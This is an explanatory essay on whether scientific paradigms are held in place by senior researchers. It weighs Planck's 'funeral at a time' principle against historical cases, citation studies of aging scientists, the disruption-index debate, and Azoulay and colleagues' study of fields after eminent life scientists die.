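# Entrenched scientific paradigms, the senior researchers who sustain them, and what happens when they leave

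## What is an entrenched paradigm, and what did Planck claim?

A paradigm is the set of questions, methods and assumptions that researchers in a scientific field share and rarely feel the need to defend. It can last because its predictions come true and its methods solve problems. It can also last because the people who built careers on it hold the professorships, sit on the grant panels, train the students and have reputations that make newcomers hesitate to challenge it. A paradigm is entrenched when it lasts partly because of this influence, and not through evidence alone.

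The best-known statement of the suspicion that science works this way comes from Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist whose work in 1900 began quantum theory. In *A Scientific Autobiography*, published in English in 1950, he wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and later scientists grow up with the idea, not because it convinces those opponents. Sociologists of science call this Planck's principle. The joke version, that science progresses funeral by funeral, comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who credited Planck. O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, traced the joke to 1975.

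### Kuhn's vocabulary

The term "paradigm" in this sense comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn called routine research within a paradigm "normal science." Scientists doing normal science use the paradigm rather than test it, for example to measure a constant more precisely or explain one more case. When a result comes out wrong, they tend to suspect the experiment or themselves before the theory. Results that don't fit can still accumulate. If they become troublesome enough and a rival paradigm is available, the field may adopt it, a change Kuhn called a "scientific revolution." Einstein's relativity, which did away with Newton's single universal time, is a standard example.

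Entrenchment may work differently in revolutions and in normal science. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, argue that revolutions are rare and that scientists who ignore a revolutionary idea put themselves at a great disadvantage. In everyday research, they argue, new ideas are not self-evidently true, so scientists have to compete for supremacy in a crowded field, which leaves more room for standing and politics. Their example is biomedical research since molecular biologists settled on the "central dogma", the account of how genetic information flows from DNA to proteins. If they are right, entrenchment should be found mainly in small clusters of related papers, where a few laboratories set the direction, and much less in the upheavals that Planck probably had in mind. Findings about these clusters may therefore not apply to whole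 paradigms.

### The quarrel behind the remark

Planck based his claim on his experience of a dispute about heat. In his 1879 doctoral dissertation, he argued that every natural process increases the total entropy of the bodies involved. Entropy measures how irreversible a process is. By his own account, hardly anyone was interested. Hermann von Helmholtz, the leading physicist in Berlin, probably never read the dissertation. Gustav Kirchhoff read it and disapproved. Rudolf Clausius, whose theory it built on, did not answer Planck's letters.

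Later he met organised opposition from the school of "energetics", led by Wilhelm Ostwald and Georg Helm, which treated the passage of heat from a hot body to a cold one as perfectly analogous to a weight sinking to a lower height. Planck thought the analogy false, because nothing can completely reverse the conduction of heat, whereas a purely mechanical process can be reversed. He believed he had a conclusive proof, but he wrote that it was impossible to be heard against "the authority of men like Ostwald, Helm and Mach" (Ernst Mach was a physicist and philosopher who did not believe in atoms).

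Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory settled the matter by explaining the growth of entropy as a statistical effect in large collections of atoms. Planck admits that the outcome would have been the same without his own contribution. By his account, a stronger argument than his persuaded the field, and he names no opponent who died unpersuaded.

Planck also needed persuading to accept Boltzmann's view of entropy. Boltzmann considered its growth only very probable, while Planck regarded it as a law without exceptions and was for years, in his own words, "to a certain extent even hostile" to the atomic theory. In 1900, at 42, he needed a theoretical basis for his new formula for the radiation of hot bodies, and only Boltzmann's statistical methods would supply one. Klein (1966), in *Thermodynamics and Quanta in Planck's Work*, describes how Planck put aside his opposition and adopted these methods,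 a step he later called "an act of desperation".

Other episodes in Planck's career also fit the remark poorly. A few pages after it in his autobiography, he describes how the experimenters Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim at first thought their measurements contradicted his radiation formula, then found an error in their calculations and soon withdrew the objection. According to Hoffmann (2008), in *Kaum eine Sitzung, die ich versäumt habe*, the chairman sharply criticised Planck's first talk to the Berlin Physical Society in 1890, yet Planck's work on the theory of electrolytes quickly won wide recognition. Even on energetics, Einstein wrote in his essay *Max Planck as Scientist* that Planck's 1896 polemic undoubtedly influenced people working in the area, though Planck remembered it differently. The remark is best read as a generalisation that Planck made in old age from one painful experience.

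Planck's claim is also milder in German. The original, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, uses the verb *pflegt* to say that this is what usually happens, and says the opponents die out *allmählich*, gradually. In a 1936 version, Planck wrote that an innovation "rarely" makes its way by converting its opponents. He was claiming a tendency, which can be refuted only by counting cases, not by citing a few quick conversions.

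### Three claims in one sentence

Before anyone can count, the remark has to come apart, because it runs together at least three claims.

The resistance claim is that older scientists accept new ideas more slowly than younger ones. A historian can test it by recording when each scientist accepted a particular idea and checking whether the older ones accepted it later.

The exclusion claim is that leading scientists keep other people out of their field. They may do this through power, by turning down grant applications, rejecting papers, or steering jobs to their own students. They may also do it through presence alone, when outsiders see a formidable figure in the field and decide to work on something else. In that case, the leader need not have done anything wrong or even know it is happening. To test the claim, researchers have to count who enters the field. To separate power from presence,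 they also have to check who controlled the money and the journals.

The opening claim is that a field changes direction once its leading scientists are gone. A natural way to test this is to compare fields that lost a leader with similar fields that did not.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Older scientists might resist stubbornly but have no control over posts or journals, in which case younger colleagues would ignore them and the field would move on long before they died. Age might make no difference to anyone's judgement, and a star of 45 might still scare off rivals. A star might keep rivals out, and the field might stay closed after the star's death because former collaborators still run the panels. A field might also change direction after a death without any resistance or exclusion, because the person who chose its problems is gone. The evidence is stronger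 for some of these claims than for others. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies gave the resistance claim little support, but their own study of 452 deaths among eminent life scientists found that outsiders moved in afterwards. The star's presence seems to have deterred these outsiders more than any control of money or journals did.

Planck's wording also implies that new ideas spread slowly. Suppose that nobody ever changes their mind, every newcomer adopts the new idea, the field stays the same size, and careers last 40 years with equal numbers of people at each stage. One fortieth of the field then turns over each year, so the new idea reaches an eighth of the field after five years and half of it after 20. If most of a field accepts a new idea within five years, either people changed their minds or the field was growing very fast. A change that takes 20 years is consistent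 with replacement alone, but slowly accumulating evidence could produce the same curve.

### Planck as an editor

Planck himself resisted one of Einstein's ideas without excluding Einstein. In 1905 Einstein, then a patent clerk, published his first papers on relativity and a paper proposing that light consists of separate packets of energy, or light quanta. All of them appeared in *Annalen der Physik*, then the leading physics journal. Planck took up relativity almost at once and was lecturing on it by 1906, but he rejected light quanta. He still rejected them in 1910, and in 1913, when he was backing Einstein for the Prussian Academy of Sciences, he asked the members not to hold that speculation against Einstein, as *Too Much Speculation* (2010), from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, recounts. Both ideas reached Planck in the same year, when he was 47, so his age cannot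 explain why he accepted one and rejected the other.

Greenberger, Erez and colleagues (2007), in *Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation*, credit Planck with letting Einstein publish the light-quantum paper despite strongly disagreeing with it. Oxford University Press (2015) describes Planck as the *Annalen*'s lead editor for theoretical work at the time. However, Planck shared responsibility for the journal from 1895, according to Hoffmann, but became an editor only in the summer of 1906, when he and Wilhelm Wien succeeded Paul Drude. The 1905 decision to publish may therefore have been more Drude's than Planck's.

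Firmer evidence comes from the years after 1906. Einstein's 1907 paper, which allowed a vibrating atom only whole multiples of a unit of energy, appeared in the *Annalen* while Planck was an editor, though Planck did not accept that idea either, even in 1913. Wolff (2008), in *Kontrovers, aber kooperativ*, draws on the letters between Planck and his fellow editor Wien. In January 1911 Planck told Wien that he feared being reproached for suppressing other people's opinions much more than for judging them too gently. In 1910 he had insisted on printing a paper by Johannes Stark, although Wien thought it worthless and Planck himself considered its theory untenable.

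Open-mindedness only partly explains this. The *Annalen* rejected no more than five or ten per cent of submissions, according to historians of the journal cited in *Einstein Versus the Physical Review* (Kennefick, 2005), so leniency was partly its usual practice. An author's standing also counted heavily. Planck worried that Stark, if refused, would stop sending the journal anything, while the editors' policy for little-known physicists was to give each one hearing, provided the work met a minimum standard, and to be more reserved after that.

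### Earned and entrenched dominance

Long dominance alone does not show that a paradigm is entrenched, since it may have lasted because it is right. The conservation of energy, for example, has been accepted since the mid-nineteenth century because the evidence supports it.

Senior scientists' refusal of a new idea is also weak evidence of entrenchment. When Planck turned down light quanta in 1910, he was defending the wave theory of light, which had a line of successes from Huygens to Maxwell and Hertz, against what he considered a few highly controversial arguments. He was wrong, but his position was not foolish given what physicists then knew. Ten years later he refused to print a manuscript by Georg Quincke, an 85-year-old emeritus professor at Heidelberg, who had postulated a kind of electrical vibration that contradicted Maxwell's theory. In that case the challenger was the old man,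 and the establishment was right. Few people retell cases like Quincke's. The stories that survive are mostly about truths that experts rejected, which probably makes entrenchment look more common than it is.

One test of whether an approach is entrenched or has earned its dominance is how its researchers respond to contrary evidence. Early in 1900 Planck was convinced that Wien's law, an existing radiation formula, followed from the second law of thermodynamics. New infrared measurements contradicted the formula, and by October he had replaced it. If an approach keeps its researchers and funding through comparable failures, something other than evidence is sustaining it. Another test is the opinion of researchers whose jobs and grants don't depend on the approach. If they rate it as highly as those whose jobs and grants do, its dominance looks earned.

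Deaths offer a cleaner test, because a death removes a person without changing the evidence. If an approach was dominant on merit, losing one of its leaders should do little to change what the field works on. If it depended on the leader's standing, people with other ideas should come in and do good work. An influx of poor work would instead suggest that the leader had been keeping up standards. Azoulay and colleagues found that the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. This is about as close to the test as large-scale data can come, though citations measure attention rather than whether a paper is correct.

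A harder difficulty is that dominance shapes the evidence. The leading approach gets most of the researchers and money, so it produces most of the results. A rival that nobody funds has little to show, so even a fair referee who compares the two will prefer the leading approach. That approach can therefore last partly because it was already dominant, even if every such judgement is sound and nobody resists or excludes anyone. Comparing how much each approach has achieved for the effort spent on it helps, but that comparison can't yet be made well for a rival that hardly anyone has tried.

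## Do older scientists resist new ideas more than younger ones?

Scholars who studied individual scientific revolutions mostly found that age was a poor predictor of whether a scientist accepted the new theory. Researchers who used citations to track millions of careers found that as scientists age, they cite older work and less often write papers that displace earlier work. These findings are compatible because only the studies of revolutions measure whether scientists accept new ideas, which is the question here.

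### Darwin's contemporaries and the geologists

The zoologist August Weismann, a student in the 1850s, recalled that Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) delighted younger students and met "anything from cool aversion to violent opposition" among older naturalists (Cox, 2009, *From the Annals Archive How Darwin Upended the World*). His account is much what Planck would have expected.

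In a 1978 study, the philosopher of science David Hull and his colleagues Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. They found that age had no influence on whether a scientist accepted the evolution of species, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. A study of this size would probably have detected an age effect that explained a tenth of the variation in acceptance, but would more often than not have missed one that explained 2 or 3 per cent. The result therefore counts heavily against the strong reading of Planck, that older scientists resist new ideas until they die, but only lightly against the milder view that they are a little slower to accept them.

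In 1980, Diamond studied a smaller dispute, over cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to economic history. Age was again a weak predictor of acceptance. The response to plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, fits Planck's claim even less well. Peter Messeri (1988) found that older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones. Job security may be part of the reason, because a junior geologist who backs the wrong theory may never get a post, while one with an established reputation can take that risk.

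All of these ideas were accepted, so they are a limited test of whether age affects resistance. Age can make little difference when the evidence is strong. A sound idea that failed for lack of supporters would be a harder test, but there would be few recorded opinions of it to count.

### New ideas in everyday research

Most new ideas are much smaller than Darwin's, and a scientist can ignore them without much consequence. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen studied such ideas in biomedicine by identifying when new terms came into use and how long the researchers who used them had been active. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, their main finding was that scientists earlier in their careers were on average more likely to try newer ideas. This is some of the better evidence for a mild version of Planck's claim, because trying an idea is closer to accepting it than most things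 a database can record. But the two still differ, since a 60-year-old biologist may believe in a new technique and not try it because they have no use for it.

Young scientists' ideas may also spread slowly for reasons other than resistance to new ideas. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of how ideas spread through biomedicine, found that scientists close to an innovator in the research network adopted ideas most when the innovator was young, while those further away adopted ideas most when the innovator was mid-career. Young scientists may be less well known to researchers outside their close contacts.

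### The 2026 study of 12.5 million scientists

In the largest study of the subject, *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (*Science*, May 2026), Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications each. They counted academic age from a scientist's first publication. The central result, as Steimer (2026) describes it in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, is that scientists' work became more novel and less disruptive with age. A paper is novel if it draws on areas of research that others had not connected. It is disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the papers it built on.

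The work scientists cited also got older, by about one month for each year of their careers. The paper a scientist cited most had typically come out two years before the scientist's own first publication, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the study's conclusions but quote its finding that, among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell sharply with career age in every field.

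Following the same people for decades avoids a problem that may have confused earlier research. In biomedicine, the least innovative scientists tend to stop publishing early, according to Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers*. Comparing all young scientists with all old ones at a single point in time can therefore hide a decline in each person, because the less innovative members of the older group have tended to drop out already. Earlier findings were mixed. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites some work that found young researchers the most creative, and other work that found the middle-aged made a disproportionate number of significant discoveries.

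Patents show a similar split. Mary Kaltenberg of Pace University and her co-authors found that the originality of solo inventors' patents rose with age, while a citation-based measure of disruptiveness fell.

### How the disruption index works

To compute the index for a paper, take all later papers that cite either the paper itself or anything in its reference list. Let N_i be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. Then

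D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

The score runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites the work it built on, to 1, when none of them do.

Suppose a chemist publishes a new way to purify a protein, and 20 later papers count towards her score. Nine cite her paper but not the older methods it improved on, three cite both, and eight cite only the older methods. Her score is (9 − 3) / 20, or 0.3. If three of those nine papers had also cited one of the older methods as a courtesy, the groups would be six, six and eight, and her score would be zero, although her method and the people using it would be the same.

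A paper's disruption score barely reflects its influence. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper scores 0.33 if two later papers cite it without its references and one cites it with them. A paper scores only 0.02 if 500 later papers cite it without its references, 300 cite it with them, and another 9,200 cite only the references.

### Do older scientists fight new ideas?

Steimer quotes Evans as saying that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them." In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, a preprint that preceded the *Science* paper, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) found evidence of the fighting. They used a neural network to sort some 236 million citations by function, such as giving background, using a method or making a comparison, based on the surrounding text. They treated every "compare or contrast" citation, about 8 per cent of the total, as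 critical. The fraction of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 per cent over 30 years of a career. Critical citations also went from older authors to younger ones more often than random pairing would produce.

"Compare or contrast" is a weak sign of hostility. A researcher who reports that her method ran faster than a rival's, or that two surveys differ by a few per cent, is contrasting her work with someone else's without resisting a new idea. The preprint also reports that scientists made fewer critical citations in fields with a higher average career age, which fits awkwardly with its argument. Cui and colleagues suggest that such fields produce less new work to criticise. That is possible, but they are then treating both more criticism and less criticism as signs of ageing.

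The preprint also reports churn rates for whole fields, meaning the share of a field's topics in one year that were not there the year before. Fields with more veterans, scientists more than 20 years into their careers, had less churn. An extra ten percentage points of veterans went with about five points less churn in computer science and about one and a half points less in physics.

A stagnant field might age because it puts off young people. To check which change tends to come first, Cui and colleagues used Granger tests, which measure whether past values of one series improve a forecast of another beyond what the second's own past provides. At a lag of one year, the share of veterans helped to predict churn in all 11 fields, and churn helped to predict the share of veterans in six. At two years, the counts were ten and four. In biology, churn predicted the share of veterans more strongly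 than the reverse at both lags. Ageing therefore comes before slower turnover more often than after it, though in several fields the influence may run both ways. Even the one-way results are weak evidence of cause, because two series that both drift over decades can pass such a test without either affecting the other. Cui and colleagues state in their preprint that they do not identify causal mechanisms.

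### What an old reference list means

A scientist's references can get older on average even if the scientist keeps citing new work. In the preprint, the average reference age rises from eight years to twelve over a 40-year career. If a paper has 30 references that are eight years old on average, adding five classics that are each 36 years old raises the average to twelve, even though the author still cites all of the original 30. Differences between fields also suggest that something other than attitude affects reference age. The average rises by about 1.7 months per career year in mathematics, where old proofs stay valid, and by about half a month in medicine.

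Steimer reports that Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans acknowledge that trainees who become heads of research groups take on leadership, administration and reviewing, which leave less time to keep up with the literature. A professor who cites what she read as a student may therefore lack the time to read newer work rather than be hostile to it.

An older scientist's habits may still affect other people. Researchers who compared preprints with the published versions found that older reviewers push authors towards older references, Pittwire reports. Because this pressure falls on other people's papers, it bears more on exclusion than on whether the reviewers can change their own minds.

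### The dispute over the index

Missing references could produce some of the decline in disruptiveness with age. If a database holds no references for a paper, it can't count later citations to them, so N_j and N_k are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that artefacts in the datasets drive the apparent long-run decline of disruptive science. If older records have more gaps, the same problem could inflate the scores of a scientist's early papers more than those of her later ones.

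Larrègue and Gingras describe a related fault in OpenAlex, the database that the 2026 study used. It omits references to works it does not hold, which makes reference lists from earlier periods look younger than they were. However, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding of a long-run decline in disruptiveness against the objection about papers without references, though it concerns calendar years, not scientists' ages. Cui and colleagues also report that data from Web of Science, a separate database, corroborate the patterns in their preprint.

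Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) raised a different objection, that citation inflation biases the scores. As reference lists grow longer over the decades, a later paper that cites the chemist's method becomes more likely to also cite one of the method's predecessors. This lowers scores over time even if science has not changed. Ranking papers only against others from the same year would remove much of this bias.

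A more serious problem is that a high disruption score may not mean a paper overturned earlier work, even when the data are clean. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that in about 74 per cent of "disruptive" citations, the later paper cites the work without its references or any of the papers that built on it. Authors often cite software, datasets and reviews this way because they are using them as components, even though these works have overturned nothing. Fang and Evans built a separate "foundation" index for papers that others cite alongside the research that grew out of them, and it identified Nobel Prize-winning papers better than the disruption index did.

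The *Science* paper reports that China and India have younger workforces and produce more disruptive work than the United States and Britain. Larrègue and Gingras reanalysed its data and found that Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive disruption scores for 57.5 and 56 per cent of their articles. China ranked 66th, with 26.9 per cent. The average career age in all three countries was between five and six years, so scientists' age doesn't explain why Iraq's share was twice China's. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the cause is local citing habits or the conditions of small, underfunded research systems.

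They conclude that the index is useless as a measure of innovation, which may go too far. A noisy measure can still show a real difference when researchers compare the same people at different ages, because many national quirks then cancel out. But the objection does mean that, without other evidence, a difference in how later papers cite young scientists' work doesn't show that young scientists overturn more established ideas.

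### The end of mandatory retirement

A change in American law provided something closer to an experiment. In 1986 Congress abolished mandatory retirement for most workers, but it let universities keep requiring tenured professors to retire at 70 until the exemption expired at the end of 1993. (Steimer attributes the change to a Supreme Court ruling, as do Larrègue and Gingras, but it came from the Age Discrimination in Employment Act.) If older scientists hold a field to older ideas, the age of references in American papers should then have risen faster than in countries without the change.

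Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans compared the United States with Britain from 1989 to 1999 and concluded that the end of mandatory retirement caused a lasting shift towards citing older literature. The gap they found was about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. A delay is reasonable, since professors past 70 would accumulate gradually, but the size of the gap is harder to explain. If references age by one month per career year, the average American author must have become 3.6 career years older relative to the average British one. If the professors who stayed on had been publishing for 45 years and everyone else for 12 on average, those professors would have had to make up about a tenth of all American authors within five years of the change. That is implausible, so either they strongly influenced what their younger colleagues cited or something else caused the gap.

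Longer data series support a different explanation. Larrègue and Gingras plotted reference ages in both countries over several decades and found a steady rise that began long before 1994, with no change in the trend afterwards. In the study's own data, the two countries started to diverge around 1989, five years too early. In Web of Science, the average reference ages for 1995 to 2024 were almost identical, at 10 years for the United States and 9.9 for Britain. Britain is also an imperfect comparison for the later years, because some of its universities set their own retirement ages. Zimmer names Oxford as one in *Is Mandatory Retirement the Answer to an Aging Workforce?*

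Larrègue and Gingras add that France, Germany and Switzerland kept mandatory retirement, yet their research is no more disruptive than that of the United States. This is weak evidence, because they had just argued that the index doesn't work for comparing countries. The reference ages are enough to show that the 1994 change provides little or no support for the view that older professors hold science back. The ages don't rule out an effect of retirement rules, since a rule that applies only to people over 70 could affect jobs and grants without changing a national average.

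### How both findings can hold

Age can shift the average across scientists yet be a poor predictor of what any one of them will do. In the preprint's statistical model of 4,677 scientists, the work they cited grew older by about an eighth of a year with each year of their careers. Individuals' baselines varied around their field's average with a standard deviation of about two years, so it takes about 16 years of ageing to match an ordinary difference between two colleagues. Researchers can measure such a trend very precisely with data on millions of careers, but differences between individuals would probably have hidden a trend of similar strength among Darwin's 78 contemporaries.

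Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more. Doubling the number of papers meant about 65 per cent more fields for Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, but about 17 per cent more for a specialised particle physicist. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, disruption fell with age for everyone, but the quarter who moved between fields most were about as disruptive late in their careers as the most specialised quarter were at the start. Some of this advantage may come from the disruption index, because readers in a new field are less likely to know, and so to cite, the older papers that a newcomer built on. Even so, the results are another reason not to judge a scientist's openness by age.

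Accepting an idea is also much easier than producing one. A 60-year-old geologist could accept plate tectonics in 1968, teach it from then on, and still spend the rest of her career finishing a survey she had begun in 1950. Messeri would accurately count her as a convert, and a citation database would just as accurately show an ageing scientist with old references and no disruptive papers.

The two kinds of study also look at different kinds of ideas. Ignoring a revolution harms a researcher, as Azoulay and colleagues argue, but a senior researcher can ignore a new protein marker or statistical method for 20 years with little harm. If age slows acceptance at all, it should mainly slow acceptance of these smaller ideas, and Bhattacharya and Packalen's result fits that. However, the effect looks too modest to explain well why a field opens up to outsiders when one eminent scientist dies.

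## What happens to a field after a leading scientist dies?

Azoulay and colleagues found in a 2019 study that after an eminent life scientist dies, former co-authors publish less on the scientist's subjects, and researchers who never worked with the scientist publish more. The study is the main quantitative evidence that a field becomes more open to outsiders after a leading scientist dies. The increase in outsiders' papers is modest overall but large among highly cited papers. It is harder to establish why the outsiders had stayed away.

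A scientist's death rarely has anything to do with the state of the field, but a scientist may retire or change subjects because the interesting problems have run out. Any later slump would then have the same cause as the departure.

### The stars and their subfields

Azoulay and colleagues started with 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession. Each qualified through grants, citations, patents, membership of a national academy, or a prestigious award earlier in their career. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while they were still publishing or holding grants. A long illness killed 229, and 185 died suddenly. On average, the 452 had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research.

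Azoulay and colleagues then had to decide which papers belonged to each star's field. They used a tool in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. The tool rates how similar two papers are by the words in their titles and abstracts and by the subject keywords that the library's indexers assign, giving more weight to rare shared terms. They did not rely on citations or co-authorship because a star's death could change both.

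They took the papers from each star's last five years on which the star was last author, the position life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. The related papers that the tool returned for each of these made up one subfield. This gave 3,076 subfields, about seven per star, with an average of 76 papers each by the year the star died. The subfields are narrow enough that half of the pairs belonging to the same star shared no papers.

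Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. He had been last author on 12 papers in the previous five years, and Azoulay and colleagues treat each one as defining a subfield. One, published in *Science* in 1998, described which genes yeast cells switch on as they form spores. Their tool for finding related papers linked it to 72 others. According to their online appendix, only eight of these had an author who had published with Herskowitz, and 22 cited his paper. Many of the people working on his subject were therefore not his associates or, on this evidence, his followers.

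Azoulay and colleagues counted as a collaborator anyone who had published with the star before the death, on any subject. They attributed a paper to collaborators if it had at least one such author, and they excluded the star's own papers. They could identify only authors who worked at American medical schools or held NIH grants, so a former co-author at a laboratory in Paris would be misclassified as a non-collaborator. Since co-authors tend to publish less after a star's death, this error probably makes the rise in papers by true non-collaborators look slightly smaller than it was.

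### How difference-in-differences works

Output in subfields defined this way rises and falls whether or not anyone dies, because the PubMed tool finds the most related papers around the year the original paper came out and fewer in the years before and after. Output in the stars' subfields therefore peaked about two years before the death and then declined. Simply comparing output before and after the death would make the death appear to cause a decline that would have happened anyway.

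Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in the affected subfields with the change in similar subfields where no star died. As controls for Herskowitz's paper, Azoulay and colleagues found ten other 1998 papers in *Science* that had a living star of similar age as last author, a similar number of authors and roughly similar citations. One was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, who had received his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. Perelson's paper had 344 citations and Herskowitz's had 514. The papers related to Perelson's became a control subfield, with 2003 as the pretend year of his death. Repeating this for the other stars produced 31,142 control subfields.

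Suppose a subfield published 10 papers a year before its star scientist died and seven a year afterwards, while comparable control subfields went from 10 to six. The subfield kept 70 per cent of its output and the controls kept 60 per cent. Dividing 0.7 by 0.6 gives 1.17, so the death was associated with a 17 per cent rise in output relative to the controls, even though the subfield shrank.

The study does the same thing with a regression. The expected number of papers in subfield *i* in year *t* is

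E(y_it) = exp[β₀ + β₁ After_it + β₂ (After_it × Died_i) + f(age_it) + δ_t + γ_i]

"After" is 1 in the years following the real or pretend death and 0 before it. "Died" is 1 if the star actually died. The last three terms account for the subfield's age, the calendar year and any fixed characteristics of the subfield. The coefficient β₂ measures the extra change in subfields that lost their star, and exp(β₂) − 1 converts it to a percentage.

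The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had died. No one can observe that, but the groups did move together in the years before the deaths and separated afterwards. When Azoulay and colleagues dropped the controls and compared the stars' subfields only with each other, however, they found trends before the deaths that would have undermined the result.

### How much changed

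After a leading scientist died, collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield relative to the controls, and non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more (95 per cent confidence interval about 2.5 to 15 per cent). The total rose by 5.2 per cent, but the interval runs from just below zero to about 11 per cent, so the data don't firmly establish that the subfields gained papers overall. NIH grants followed the same pattern. Azoulay said "It's not a revolution" in the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), which puts the overall expansion at around 7 per cent.

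If a subfield would have published 10 papers a year had its star lived, and collaborators would have written the average share of 11 per cent, the star's death would cut the collaborators' output from 1.1 papers a year to 0.87. Non-collaborators' output would rise from 8.9 to 9.67. The total would rise by 5.4 per cent to 10.54, close to the direct estimate of 5.2 per cent, which amounts to about one extra paper every two years. Most subfields in the study were smaller. They averaged fewer than four papers a year, so the typical net gain was about one paper every five years.

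Azoulay and colleagues write that the collaborators' losses largely offset the newcomers' gains. In this sum, the losses offset only about 30 per cent of the gains, but the total is uncertain enough that a full offset is possible.

Output was falling both in subfields where the star had died and in the controls, where the star was still alive. Non-collaborators' output fell less steeply after a death than in the controls, so the percentages don't mean that the subfields grew. The gap between the two groups kept widening over the following ten years, so this was not a brief burst of tributes or of scientists finishing a dead colleague's projects.

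The increase was concentrated among the most-cited papers. The table ranks non-collaborators' papers against all biomedical papers published in the same year.

| Long-run citation rank | Coefficient (β₂) | Change after the death |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.028 | −3% |
| Second quarter | 0.008 | +1% |
| Third quarter | 0.031 | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.125 | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 0.232 | +26% |
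| Top 1 per cent | 0.320 | +38% |

The changes in the lower three quarters are indistinguishable from zero. The 38 per cent increase applies to very few papers. By the year of the death, the average subfield had accumulated only 1.3 non-collaborator papers in the top 1 per cent, so a 38 per cent increase would mean about one extra top paper for every two subfields. Still, the pattern makes it hard to argue that the stars had mainly been keeping up standards.

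### How firm the numbers are

Azoulay and colleagues' main estimate is that non-collaborators' papers in a subfield rise by 8.6 per cent after a star scientist dies. The estimate stayed positive under many changes in method, but its size varied. When they drew the subfields more broadly, the rise was about 13 per cent. With only one control for each affected subfield, it was 5 per cent and no longer statistically significant. When they merged all of a star's subfields into one, it was 28 per cent. They describe the 28 per cent result as similar in magnitude to the main one, but it is more than three times as large. "A modest rise" is probably a better summary of the evidence than 8.6 per cent.

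Whether the death was expected matters more. Non-collaborators' papers rose by about 14 per cent after an anticipated death, but by less than 3 per cent after a sudden one, and the true figure for sudden deaths could easily be zero. Sudden deaths are a better test of the effect of the death itself, because a scientist with a long illness has time to hand over projects and choose successors, and the laboratory may wind down before the death. If outsiders were responding to the death alone, the increase should be at least as clear after a sudden death.

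The difference between the two groups is small enough, given their margins of error, that it could be due to chance. Among the top 1 per cent of papers by citations, the rise was also almost the same in both groups, at 40 per cent after anticipated deaths and 36 per cent after sudden ones. The least cited papers seem, if anything, to have become rarer after sudden deaths. The study's best-supported finding is therefore that outsiders publish more highly cited work after a star dies. It is less certain that they publish more papers of all kinds.

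Leaving out the subfields of stars who died of heart attacks, about 14 per cent of the stars, made the estimated effect of a star's death slightly larger. This is evidence against reverse causation, in which the stress of losing a scientific fight helps kill the star, most plausibly through a heart attack.

### Who came in, and what they worked on

The newcomers were mostly outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues calculated how much of each non-collaborator's earlier work fell within the star's subfields. Papers by scientists who had published nothing there rose by 12 per cent, and papers by those with up to about 6 per cent of their work there rose by 10 per cent. Papers by scientists who were more involved did not increase. The star's long-standing rivals did not take over, even though they knew the subject best.

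This fits only half of Planck's remark. The field did open to newcomers after the death, but hardly any of them belonged to a new generation that had grown up with a new idea. First-time authors wrote just over 1 per cent of the papers in these subfields, and the data are too limited to show whether they wrote more after a death. Most of the growth came from scientists who already had a record in another subject. Some of them were still rising in their careers, since papers by people who would later join a national academy or become Howard Hughes investigators, a sought-after appointment for mid-career biologists, increased by 23 per cent.

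The outsiders worked on the subfield's central topics. When Azoulay and colleagues divided the papers by their similarity to the star's own, the number in the closer half rose by about 10 per cent, while the number in the more distant half barely changed. The new papers drew on sources from outside the subfield. The number of papers that cited nothing from within it rose by 14 per cent, while the number that cited at least one earlier paper from it did not rise. The extra papers also tended to cite recent work. In Herskowitz's subfield, the typical newcomer would be someone who studied the same spore-forming genes with a method from, say, cancer research, and cited the cancer papers rather than the yeast ones.

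After a star's death, the number of newcomers' papers that cited none of the star's work rose by 16 per cent, but the number that did cite it also rose, by 8 per cent.

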